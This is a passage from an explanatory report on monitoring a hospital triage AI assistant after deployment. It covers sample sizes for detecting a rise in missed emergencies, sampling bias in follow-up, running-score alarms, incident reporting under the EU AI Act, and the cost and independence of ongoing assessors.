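Suppose the assistant missed 2 percent of emergencies when a busy hospital bought it, and now misses 4 percent. The hospital wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of confirmed emergencies it needs is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

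The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection. Among 390 emergencies, the hospital would expect about eight misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one. It would raise the alarm at 13 misses.

The hospital sees 200 patients a day, of whom 4 percent, or eight, are emergencies. The time it needs depends on how many patients it traces to find out what was wrong with them:

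| Miss rate rises from 2 percent to | Confirmed emergencies needed | Time if the hospital traces every patient | Time if it traces a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1,400 | About six months | Nearly two years |
| 4 percent | 390 | About seven weeks | Over six months |
| 10 percent | 40 | Five days | Three weeks |

Monitoring can catch a disaster quickly, but a modest decline could go undetected until the version that caused it has been replaced. If the hospital traces a quarter of patients, it needs six months to detect a rise in the miss rate to 4 percent. In that time, the assistant would miss about 62 emergencies, 31 more than at the old rate. Tracing a smaller share of patients slows detection without reducing the work, because the hospital still has to trace about 9,750 patients to detect the rise.

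The quarter of patients the hospital traces must also be chosen at random. Suppose the assistant misses 16 of 400 emergencies. The hospital learns the outcome for a quarter of the 384 patients rated correctly, because many of them stay on its wards, but for only an eighth of the 16 missed, because most of them go home. Its records then contain two misses among 98 emergencies, so it still calculates a miss rate of about 2 percent when the true rate has doubled to 4 percent. The hospital could largely avoid this error by choosing patients at random when they arrive and telephoning them a week later, if most of them answer.

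A hospital that runs a new seven-week check seven times a year has about a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the assistant never gets worse. The hospital can instead keep a running score that it updates as data arrive. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 2 to 4 percent, it adds 34 points for each missed emergency and subtracts 1 for each correctly rated one, never letting the score go below zero. On average, the score falls when the miss rate is 2 percent and climbs when it is 4 percent. The hospital investigates when the score passes a limit, which a statistician sets according to how many false alarms the staff can tolerate.

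The hospital can detect some warning signs without tracing anyone. In the company's trial, the assistant gave the top rating to 272 of 2,000 patients, or 13.6 percent. If that share fell to 10 percent at this hospital, a week's ratings would be enough to show that chance was an unlikely explanation. The cause might be harmless, such as the end of the flu season, but the hospital would know to look for it.

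### What incident reports add

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, a nurse might report that the assistant ignores everything a patient types after the first line. An engineer could not locate that fault from the miss rate alone.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone may have died as a result. If the assistant is a medical device, most reports go through the reporting system under medical device law. Both systems depend on someone first suspecting that the software was involved.

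Reports undercount errors, especially when a missed patient ends up at another hospital. A nurse who corrects a rating may see nothing to report, since nobody was harmed. Others may be too busy, or worry that they will be blamed for following the assistant.

Undercounting also hides changes. The hospital in the example has about 240 emergencies a month, so the assistant misses about five a month at the old rate and ten at the new one. If staff report one miss in five, the hospital receives about two reports a month instead of one. Even at the old rate, two or more reports would arrive in about a quarter of months, so nobody would have much reason to suspect a change. A rise in reports can also be a good sign, if it follows training that encouraged staff to report more.

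The hospital can use its random follow-up to estimate how many misses staff don't report. If it estimates ten misses a month and staff report two, they are reporting about a fifth of them. AIUC recommends recording near misses as well as incidents, along with how long detection took, which safeguard limited the harm and which configuration was running. Recording the configuration is particularly useful because it can link a cluster of reports to a single update.

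### The cost of continuous assessment

An assessor could shorten many of these delays by checking the assistant throughout the year, but repeating the original trial every quarter would be a poor way to do it. The smallest trial that can support the 2 percent claim needs about 3,725 patients. If three physicians each spend three minutes on every patient, labelling takes about 560 hours in total. Even an assistant that misses only 1 percent of emergencies would almost certainly fail at least one of the four trials each year.

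Matching the check to the change would be cheaper. The assessor could rerun saved cases every night, compare versions at each update and follow up a random sample of patients throughout the year. Labelling the 150 disagreements between two versions would take the same three physicians about 22 hours. The assessor would then need a full trial only for a new purpose, a very different model or a result that nobody can explain.

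An assessor who stays for years learns where the product tends to fail and can tell whether the company fixed last year's problems. But the assessor may come to depend on the fee, get to know the company's engineers, or advise on a repair and later have to judge it. The Federal Reserve wants people who challenge a bank's models to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. It also considers the rigour of a review more important than its place in the organisation. That may be true of a bank's own staff, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on an outside assessor's rigour if the company pays the assessor, even if the rules limit how long the assessor can stay.

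AIUC adds that relying on a few assessors or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence", in which many buyers make the same mistake at once. The hospitals could have a second assessor recheck a random fifth of the first one's results, as in Gujarat, and bar anyone who assesses the assistant from advising on how to fix it. They could also pay the assessor themselves for a single three-year term. The assessor would then have little to gain by pleasing the company, although the hospitals would lose someone who knew the product well when the term ended.
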